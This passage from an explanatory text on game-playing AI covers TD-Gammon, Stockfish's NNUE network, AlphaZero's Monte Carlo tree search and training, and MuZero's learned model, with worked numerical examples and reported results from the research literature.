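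TD-Gammon soon came close to the best human players. In 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of them. Version 2.0, which had more training and a two-ply search, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about thirty years they had played certain opening rolls by placing a checker where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis rated moving a back checker higher, and the old play almost disappeared from tournaments.

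TD-Gammon chose moves using estimates that were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, even though a master's decision can depend on much smaller differences. The errors are correlated, as in chess, and Tesauro explains that they mostly cancel when the program compares moves.

The network was weaker where exact calculation mattered. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, rated its judgment in complicated positions far above his own but could find better moves in some technical endings. He thought chess computers were the opposite, excellent at calculation but poor at judging vague positions.

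The network learned how to score positions, but Tesauro supplied the rules, the description of the board, the hand-designed features added later, and the rule for choosing the move with the highest expected outcome. He excluded the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, from training and handled it with a formula from the 1970s.

He also set the value of each result. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of a normal win and a 10% chance of a gammon, and gives Black 35% and 5%. White's expected score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 − 0.35 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.25 points. If gammons counted only as normal wins, the same estimates would give 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A programmer could make that change without retraining the network, but the network's estimates would still be for games between players trying for gammons.

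### Stockfish's learned evaluation

Backgammon suited this kind of training unusually well. The dice force the program into a wide variety of positions, while a program learning a game without chance may see only a narrow range and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. A small change to a backgammon position also tends to change the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess, moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

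Chess programmers first used temporal-difference learning to set the weights of handwritten features. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver tuned such weights through games on the Internet. They also report an experiment by Beal and Smith, whose program learned only piece values, through self-play. After about 2,000 games, the learned values were at least as sensible as the traditional ones Shannon used.

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, still used a handwritten evaluation function when it lost to AlphaZero in 2017. The developers tuned the function with Fishtest, which plays thousands of games between two versions of the program to test whether a change helps.

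In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first developed for shogi. The search still needed to score a vast number of positions per second, and an ordinary network would have been too slow. NNUE saves work by using the similarity between successive positions. Its first layer adds up numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the numbers for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3, without recomputing the rest of the sum. In the early networks, these numbers also depended on where the king stood, so a king move required more work.

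Even so, the network was slower than the handwritten function. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it roughly halved search speed but still made the program stronger. As an early compromise, a code change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) used the network only when material was fairly balanced and the handwritten function in other positions.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the handwritten function. In the first, the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, for a score of 63%. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The second test, with more time and more processor threads, gave a lead of about 89 points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger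 than its predecessor. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*, rates the handwritten function about 250 points below later networks, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to score about 81%. The developers deleted the handwritten function in August 2023.

Unlike TD-Gammon, the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions, which a chess program had produced by searching each one to a moderate depth. In the early training recipe, Stockfish produced the first set of evaluations by searching with its handwritten function. Training a network to give immediately an answer that would otherwise take a search is called amortization. A network trained this way can learn to give a low score immediately to a position like Berliner's, where a bishop is about to be trapped, even though counting the pieces reveals no problem. Stockfish then searches using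 the network, so its search starts from better estimates than the search that produced the training data did. Researchers have since trained a transformer on Stockfish's scores and had it play without search.

More recent networks are trained on evaluations from a different source. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. They also redesigned the network's inputs and removed a smaller second network. In Stockfish's own tests, version 19 was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 18 came out only on 31 January 2026, according to the release record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), with a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. The developers say that Stockfish consistently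 finishes first in computer chess championships. These comparisons between programs don't show how close any of them is to perfect play.

People still write Stockfish's alpha-beta search and the rules of the game, including what counts as a win, loss or draw. The network is trained to match scores, which doesn't require it to represent checkmate as a goal. The developers use game results at a separate stage, when they play the new version against the old one to decide which to keep. Samuel used results in much the same way when he copied Alpha's weights to Beta after Beta lost.

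For a while, users could compare the network with the handwritten function, because the first version with NNUE had a setting that switched between them. The same search used the scores from either one. The definition of a win was the same under both settings, but the program's move could differ in any position where the search had to stop early.

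## AlphaZero: learned evaluation and move choice inside a tree search

Stockfish's developers put a learned evaluation function into a search that programmers had refined for decades. In 2017, DeepMind had already changed more of the design with AlphaZero, whose search has no chess-specific rules for ordering or discarding moves.

One neural network both scores positions and suggests moves. Given a position s, it computes

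(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The list p gives each move a probability, so it serves as the policy. The number v runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It estimates the final result for the player about to move, so it serves as the evaluation function.

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which came from Go programs. Early Go programs that used MCTS scored a position by playing the game out to the end many times, with quick moves based on handwritten features, and reached a strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, added neural networks but still learned partly from human games and played some positions out to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which did neither. AlphaZero is a more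 general version of AlphaGo Zero, and DeepMind trained separate copies for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### One simulation

The program builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each move a from a position s in the tree, it stores the probability P(s,a) that the network gave the move, the number of visits N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. Each simulation has four steps:

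1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program picks a move by the rule below, follows it, and repeats this until it comes to a position that is not yet in the tree. Programmers call this position a leaf.
2. Expansion: it adds the leaf to the tree and uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves there.
3. Network evaluation: it runs the network once on the leaf. The probabilities become the stored P values for the leaf's moves, and v becomes the leaf's value. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the actual result instead.
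4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the current position. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and includes the leaf's value in the average. It switches the sign at alternate plies, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

During selection, the program picks the move with the highest score under the formula

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from s and c is a constant. The Q term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favors moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried, and c sets the balance between the two.

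Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made 36 visits so far, so √N(s) is 6.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.6 | 30 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 6 / 31 = 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 6 / 6 = 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Z | −0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 6 / 2 = 0.45 | 0.25 |

The program picks Y, even though X has a better average and a higher probability, because it has already tried X 30 times. Suppose the simulation continues from Y to a leaf worth 0.65 to the player choosing the move. Y's average rises from 0.05 to (5 × 0.05 + 0.65) / 6 = 0.15, and its visit count rises to six. If no average changed after that, the program would pick Y in the next twelve simulations and then go back to Z. Z has a poor average, but a move's second term keeps growing while the program picks other moves.

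When the simulations run out in a match, the program plays the most visited move, which here is X, even though Y now has the higher average. X's average over 30 visits is more reliable than Y's over six, and if Y really is better, further simulations would shift the visits toward it.

The network's probabilities can also keep the search from trying a move. An untried move starts with a Q of 0. If the network gave it a probability of 0.001, its score after 800 visits to the position is 1.5 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.04. As long as some other move scores higher, the program doesn't try the move. Shannon's proposed type B program would also have risked missing sacrifices.

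### Averages instead of minimax

AlphaZero's search averages the values it finds, while minimax takes the best or worst of them. In the scholar's mate position, Black is considering the knight move that allows White's queen to give checkmate on f7. Suppose the first four simulations through this move return an average of 0.2 for Black, and the fifth reaches the checkmate, where the game ends with a result of −1. A minimax search would lower the value of the knight move to −1 at once, but AlphaZero's average falls only to −0.04.

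The average falls with further simulations because the selection rule also picks White's replies. The capture on f7 now has a perfect score for White, so later simulations that try the knight move will nearly always reach it. Eleven more such simulations would lower the average to −0.70, although the program would probably have switched to other moves before then. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this type of search converges on the minimax value in the long run.

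Averaging is slow to register a single refutation, but it may suit neural networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argued in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first paper on AlphaZero, that a network can make odd errors in individual positions, and that averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors, whereas minimax passes the largest ones up the tree. Berliner had found this weakness of minimax in earlier chess programs. This is a plausible explanation of why AlphaZero worked, but it doesn't show that networks need a search that averages, because Stockfish has since become much stronger by combining a network with alpha-beta.

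### The training loop

Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before every move, with 800 simulations in AlphaZero's case. For each position, it saves the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result z for the player who was about to move. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

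The first term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result. The second penalizes the network for giving low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third, scaled by the constant k, discourages large weights.

In the example above, the visit counts ended at 30, 6 and 1 out of 37, so the policy's targets are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. The network had given those moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the second term is 0.67, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the targets. If the network had valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Each training step uses thousands of positions and changes the weights only slightly.

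The policy therefore learns to predict the search's result without running it. Stockfish's networks also learn from search results, but they learn scores instead of move preferences, and the process can stop after one round of search and training. AlphaZero uses the improved network straight away in the search, which then produces better targets for the next round of training. It trains its value estimate on the final results of games, without the step-by-step corrections of temporal-difference learning.

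The loop only works if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. It generally should, because it examines the positions that follow each move, and some of its lines reach the end of the game, where the result is known. At the start the network's estimates are uninformative, so those results are the only useful information. The network learns from them to recognize positions that are nearly won or lost. A search that begins a few moves earlier can then use those estimates, and so on back through the game. Silver and colleagues describe this as policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it.

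Dice vary the positions in backgammon, but Go and chess have no dice, so DeepMind added randomness during training. Random noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the move probabilities at the position where each search starts. This lets the search try moves that the network would otherwise rule out, and the search can still reject them if they are bad. AlphaGo Zero also chose each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search had visited that move, and then switched to playing the most visited move.

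AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. After three hours, its play focused on capturing stones, as human beginners' play does. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It found many standard corner sequences that professionals play and later favored some previously unknown variations. But it learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

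The researchers also trained an identical network to predict human moves. It chose the same move as professionals in about 54% of positions, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. Even so, the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within a day.

### What the search approximates

DeepMind's researchers designed the selection rule by hand, and at first nobody had a full explanation of why visit counts made such good training targets. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the rule approximately solves a precise problem. The problem is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximize

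Σ y(a) Q(s,a) − λ KL(P, y).

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities P, and is zero when the two are equal. The number λ determines how heavily this departure counts against y. It equals c√N / (A + N), where N is the number of visits and A the number of legal moves, so it shrinks as the search continues. The best y therefore stays close to the network's policy after a few simulations, but after a great many it puts nearly all the probability on the move with the highest average value.

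The exact solution is y(a) = λP(s,a) / (α − Q(s,a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Grill and colleagues proved that the selection rule always picks a move whose share of visits, counting one extra visit for every move, is no greater than its share in this solution. The visit shares would therefore converge on the solution if it stayed fixed.

It changes during the search because the averages change. In the example, after the visit that raised Y's average to 0.15, λ is about 0.23 and the numbers are as follows.

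| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Share of visits | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Z | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Y now has the best average, and the exact solution raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.37. The visit shares would instead train the network to lower it to 0.16, because most visits took place before the search found the good leaf. With hundreds of simulations, the visit shares get closer to the exact solution. Grill and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's performance drops sharply when the number of simulations is small compared with the number of moves. A variant that used the exact solution outperformed the original on Atari video games and continuous control tasks, especially when simulations were few.

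AlphaZero's policy can change the move it plays, whereas good move ordering in alpha-beta saves time without changing the value the search returns. AlphaZero's search combines its estimates of the result with the network's existing move preferences, and a mistaken preference loses its influence only as simulations accumulate.

### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 25 games with White and three with Black and drew the other 72. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already searched.

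Critics immediately objected to the match conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad said the fixed time per move made useless the work Stockfish's developers had put into deciding when to spend extra time on a critical move. He also objected that the Stockfish version was a year old, that it ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its memory was much too small for that many threads. He expected a match under normal conditions to produce many more draws. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes another critic, Collados, who found the time limit odd because most human and computer competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

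Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that, as he understood it, AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", since Stockfish ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy. He also thought it misleading to speak of four hours of learning without mentioning how much hardware AlphaZero used. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 of Google's chips for neural networks, called TPUs. It played 44 million chess games in about nine hours, or roughly 1,360 per second.

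A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new 1,000-game match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish had the settings from its 2016 championship final, with 44 threads on 44 cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and exact tables for endgames with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won from the openings used in the championship. chess24 judged these matches much more rigorous than the original.

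The critics were partly right. AlphaZero still won the second match, but its score fell from 64% to 57.5%, which cut its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had expected. Because the matches differed in several ways, these figures don't show how much each complaint mattered.

The hardware is harder to compare. AlphaZero played on one machine with four TPUs and 44 processor cores. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two kinds of chip. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. But it did far more computation per position, so the position count overstates its efficiency.

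AlphaZero beat an older version of Stockfish that still used a handwritten evaluation function. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, and in their own tests it brought a larger gain than AlphaZero's lead in the 1,000-game match, though the test conditions were different. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero called into question the belief that alpha-beta was inherently superior for chess. Stockfish's later record does not support the belief that alpha-beta is inherently inferior, either.

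### Strength with and without search

AlphaZero's results depend on both its network and its search. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search. After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers entered both the full program and the network alone in a tournament with five seconds per move. The network alone played whichever move it gave the highest probability.

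| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games, so the gap, taken literally, means the bare network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. No tournament could measure such a gap directly, and the estimate depends on the programs rated in between. The bare network was still strong, rated only 89 points below the program that had used search to beat the European champion.

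The comparison removes search from play but not from training. The network had trained for 40 days to reproduce the results of searches, so its 3,055 points still partly reflect search. A network trained without any search might have done much worse, but this experiment does not measure the difference.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied how far extra training can replace search during play. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its rules are simple, and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board's size. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He set the rating of perfect play at zero, using an existing program that plays perfectly at these sizes.

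During training, each search built a tree of 64 positions. Jones then had snapshots trained on the 9×9 board play with trees of between one and 512 positions. Larger trees made the same network considerably stronger, up to a limit. Among players of equal strength, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much computation in search. For example, a network that needs a tree of 300 positions to reach a certain level could reach it with a tree of 20 after ten times the training. This exchange ends when the tree is down to a single position.

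Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move in one position while training has to improve play in all of them. But training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so a program that will play many games may benefit more from extra training. He cautioned that some of the regularities he found might be specific to Hex and its simple rules. His best networks also reached perfect play, which left no room for improvement through search, and no chess or Go program is known to be close to perfect play.

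How much search adds to a trained network depends on the game and on what the network has already learned. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, continued to improve at Go as its search time rose from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In Atari games, it played well with a single simulation and gained little beyond about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari policy had already absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

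### What people supplied

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning with no knowledge of the game except the rules, which is a fair contrast with Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns. But AlphaZero relies heavily on the rules. Its tree search uses them to list the legal moves, find the position that follows each move, and recognize when the game is over.

| Part | Where it came from in AlphaZero |
|---|---|
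| Objective | People set it: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| World model | People wrote it: the exact rules of the game |
| Evaluation function | The network learned it from the results of self-play |
| Policy | The network learned it from the visit counts of searches |
| Search | People wrote it, including the selection rule and its constant |

AlphaZero's designers also arranged the network's inputs as a grid to match the board, scaled the random noise to the typical number of legal moves, and scored very long chess games as draws. For AlphaGo Zero, they had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training positions. They didn't do this for AlphaZero because chess doesn't have the same symmetry, but AlphaZero still won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

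The treatment of draws shows how the objective can change which move a program chooses. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough in Go because its games had no draws. AlphaZero estimates the expected result. Suppose one chess move leads to a win 40% of the time and otherwise to a draw, while another leads to a win 55% of the time and otherwise to a loss. A program that maximized the probability of winning would choose the second move. AlphaZero's scoring gives the first an expected result of 0.40 and the second 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so it would choose the first. The network could not have learned from the training games which of these objectives to use.

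AlphaZero resembles the agent that lc proposed in the discussion of wrapper-minds, a short written loop that consults a learned component. But AlphaZero's network has a much easier task than lc's oracle. It never has to predict what a move will do, because the written rules determine the result of each move in the tree exactly.

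## MuZero: planning with a learned model

In 2019, DeepMind published MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches using a neural network instead of written rules to predict what each move leads to. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted a planning method for fields such as robotics and industrial control, where nobody can supply exact rules or a perfect simulator.

Other researchers had already trained programs to predict what would happen next, often in the form of the entire next image. These models used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the choice of move. In Atari games, they performed much worse than programs that did no planning. MuZero's network predicts only what its search uses: the reward for a move, the value of the resulting situation, and the policy there.

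### One imagined move

The network has three parts:

- The representation function h turns the program's observations into a block of numbers, the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

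The number k counts the imagined moves since the real position.

In the earlier scholar's mate position, with Black to move, the representation function receives the last 100 board positions, because some draws in chess depend on earlier moves. It produces a hidden state with 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. To examine the knight move to f6, the search gives the dynamics function this hidden state and a code marking the knight's starting and ending squares. The dynamics function returns a new hidden state, s¹. This is an array of numbers rather than a board position, and the numbers for f6 don't have to represent a knight.

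The prediction function then uses s¹ to assign a probability to each of White's moves. If training has gone well, most of the probability goes to the queen's capture on f7. The search passes s¹ and that move to the dynamics function, which returns s². The prediction function should evaluate s² as a certain loss for Black.

The tree search is otherwise close to AlphaZero's, with two changes for video games, where players score points during play and the total has no fixed upper limit. First, the search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the value of its final state, discounting later amounts by a factor of 0.997 per step in Atari. A two-move path with predicted rewards of 1 and 0 that ends in a state valued at 10 has a total of 1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 10 = 10.94. Second, the search rescales its average values to between 0 and 1 to fit the formula for selecting moves. If the averages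 in the tree range from 8 to 12, an average of 11 becomes 0.75.

### Training over five steps

Like AlphaZero, MuZero learns from games in which it searches before every move. For each training example, the program takes a position from a stored game together with the five moves that followed. The network receives only the starting position. It applies the dynamics function once for each of the five real moves and makes predictions at every step. Training reduces the loss

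l = Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to K = 5. The three terms in the brackets penalize errors in the reward, the value and the policy, and the last term discourages large weights. The target u is the reward the environment actually gave, and π, as in AlphaZero, is each move's share of the search's visits. At k = 0 there is no reward to predict, because the network has not yet imagined a move.

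The value target z is the final result in board games. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target combines the next ten rewards with an estimate of what comes after them:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀.

Here γ is the discount factor and ν is the value the search gave the situation ten steps later. So in Atari, MuZero corrects its estimates partly with later estimates, as TD-Gammon did.

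This loss trains all three functions together. If the predicted value after the fifth move is wrong, the error's gradient passes back through the prediction function, five uses of the dynamics function, and the representation function. No term in the loss compares the hidden state after three imagined moves with the one that the representation function would compute from the real position three moves later, so the hidden states can take any form that leads to good predictions. Training follows only moves that the program played, so it never directly corrects the dynamics function's predictions about moves the program avoids.

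### What people still supplied

MuZero's learned model is not given the game rules, but the program around it still uses them in several places. Schrittwieser and colleagues' description of MuZero as playing without any knowledge of the rules is therefore true only of the learned model.

| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the current position | Written rules | Written rules |
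| Legal moves deeper in the search | Written rules | Learned policy, which gives illegal moves little probability |
| Position after an imagined move | Written rules | Learned hidden state |
| Recognizing the end of a game during search | Written rules | No test; the learned value has to reflect the result |
| Results of training games | Written rules | Written rules |
| Search procedure | People wrote it | People wrote it |

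The designers also chose how to lay out the board and encode the moves, and decided that chess needed a history of 100 positions.

The largest change to the search itself is how it treats finished games. Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's does not test for checkmate. It takes a value from the network at a checkmate, as it does at any other position, and later simulations can continue past the mate with illegal moves. To keep these lines from harming the search, training treats the end of a game as a state that every further move leads back to, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

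For board games, MuZero's training loss omits the reward term, so information about who won reaches the search only through the value function. Every score the search compares is therefore an estimate, even one move before checkmate. The written definition of a win affects the search only through training.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined search lines that continue past the end of the game in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one search tree, the search continued after Black had won and reached a move that gave White five in a row as well, but the predicted value still favored Black. The same tree contained an illegal move that put a stone on an occupied point. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

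### Value equivalence

A model is value equivalent if it predicts the right rewards and values, whether or not it reproduces the environment's states. In an invented game, for example, the player starts in a red, blue or green room and ends the game by going through one of two doors.

| Room | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 point | 0 points |
| Blue | 1 point | 0 points |
| Green | 0 points | 1 point |

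A model trained to reproduce the image has to distinguish red from blue, but a value-equivalent model can safely give these two rooms the same hidden state, because each door gives the same reward in both.

Merging the red and green rooms is unsafe. A model that merges them and predicts one point for either door would be right about a player who always chooses the correct door. But it would be wrong about a player who always goes left, because that player gets nothing in the green room. If all the training games came from the first player, the reward and value terms would never penalize the mistake. MuZero's policy term would discourage this particular merger, because the two rooms require different moves.

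Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, made this dependence on the player exact. Let v_π(s) be the expected total reward from state s under policy π, and let ṽ_π(s) be the total that the model implies. The model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π.

They proved that if Π includes every deterministic policy (one that always makes the same move in a given state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Such a model can still get individual moves wrong. On a grid divided into four rooms, one of their models made many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

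Grimm and colleagues showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces the value-equivalence error, but only for the policy that generated the games. They then added a loss term for earlier policies, which raised the median Atari score by a small but significant amount.

A value-equivalent model also depends on what the game rewards. If the invented game stopped rewarding the left door in blue rooms, a model that had merged red and blue could not represent the change without retraining. By contrast, the chess rules written into AlphaZero would work just as well for a player trying to lose.

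### Results in board games and Atari

DeepMind trained MuZero separately on Go, chess, shogi and each of 57 Atari games. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go when both programs ran 800 simulations per move. Its network had only 16 blocks of layers, compared with AlphaZero's 20. AlphaZero's network has to analyze every new board from the beginning, but Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's hidden states may store earlier computation, so that each further use of the dynamics function deepens the analysis.

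Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Ms. Pacman, random play scored 307 points, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, which comes to 3,659%. The table compares MuZero with the best earlier programs, neither of which planned ahead. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, runs new searches on its old games with the latest network to get more training from the same experience.

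| Program | Median score | Mean score | Frames of play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but it failed completely in some games, which the averages don't show. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play in Skiing. Its twenty billion frames of training amount to more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

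Longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, even when both had ten seconds per move. In Atari, its scores leveled off and then fell slightly when searches became much longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model.

### How accurate the model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the model separately from the rest of the program. They trained 30 MuZero agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 for one million steps on Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each sequence of moves had one correct outcome.

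He and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted total reward for a sequence of moves was from the true total:

error = |Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ uₜᵏ|.

In this formula, r is the real reward and u is the model's prediction of it. Cart Pole gives a point for each step the pole stays up. If a sequence of eight moves earns five points before the pole falls, and the model predicts eight, the error is about three.

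The model was accurate for short sequences of the kind its own agent would play. Its errors grew as sequences got longer, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) covered in training. The researchers then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight moves in Cart Pole and four moves in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the worse the model's prediction tended to be.

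This matters for planning, because a better policy may make moves that the current one avoids. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later. If a model doesn't predict higher returns for a better policy, a deeper search in that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the researchers compared only five steps of play there.

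In a final experiment, He and colleagues had the agents plan with either the learned model or the true one. Some searches used the learned policy, and others gave every move the same starting probability. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Without the policy's guidance, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy, planning in the learned model improved on the policy's own play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than planning in the true model did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

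Besides saving time, as it does in AlphaZero, MuZero's policy therefore keeps the search among moves whose consequences the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's errors were smaller along lines guided by the policy. The drawback is that a good move is harder to discover if the policy assigns it a low probability. AlphaZero may also be slow to try such a move, but once it does, it uses the rules to determine the result correctly, whereas MuZero may predict the wrong consequences.

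These results don't apply directly to Go, because they come from three single-player tasks and the planning test left out MuZero's value network. MuZero's success with long searches in Go doesn't contradict them either. The policy also guided those searches, so they would have rarely explored the moves where a learned model is weakest.

Guei and colleagues investigated why search works despite such errors. They trained small MuZero networks on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, with an added decoder that turned hidden states back into boards or screens. The decoded boards were clear for the first few imagined moves and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari screens were worse, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing. Because the decoder's loss also shaped the hidden states, an ordinary MuZero network probably retains less than these pictures show.

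The values also became less accurate, but in Go they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average of 15 successive values had a much smaller error than a single value. MuZero's search relies on averages. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once simulations reached the thousands.

Some later versions of MuZero address these weaknesses, and others extend it to new kinds of problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers half a dozen of them. EfficientZero adds a term to the loss that compares the hidden state after an imagined move with the one computed from the real next observation, which the original loss did not do. Gumbel MuZero changes the search so that it performs well in Go with only two or four simulations, as He and colleagues note. Sampled MuZero handles continuous actions, such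 as the movements of a robot arm, by searching over a sample of them. Stochastic MuZero handles chance events. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it inserts a learned "afterstate" between the agent's move and the next state, much as a backgammon program separates a move from the dice roll that follows. *OptionZero* (2025) plans with learned options, courses of action that last several steps.

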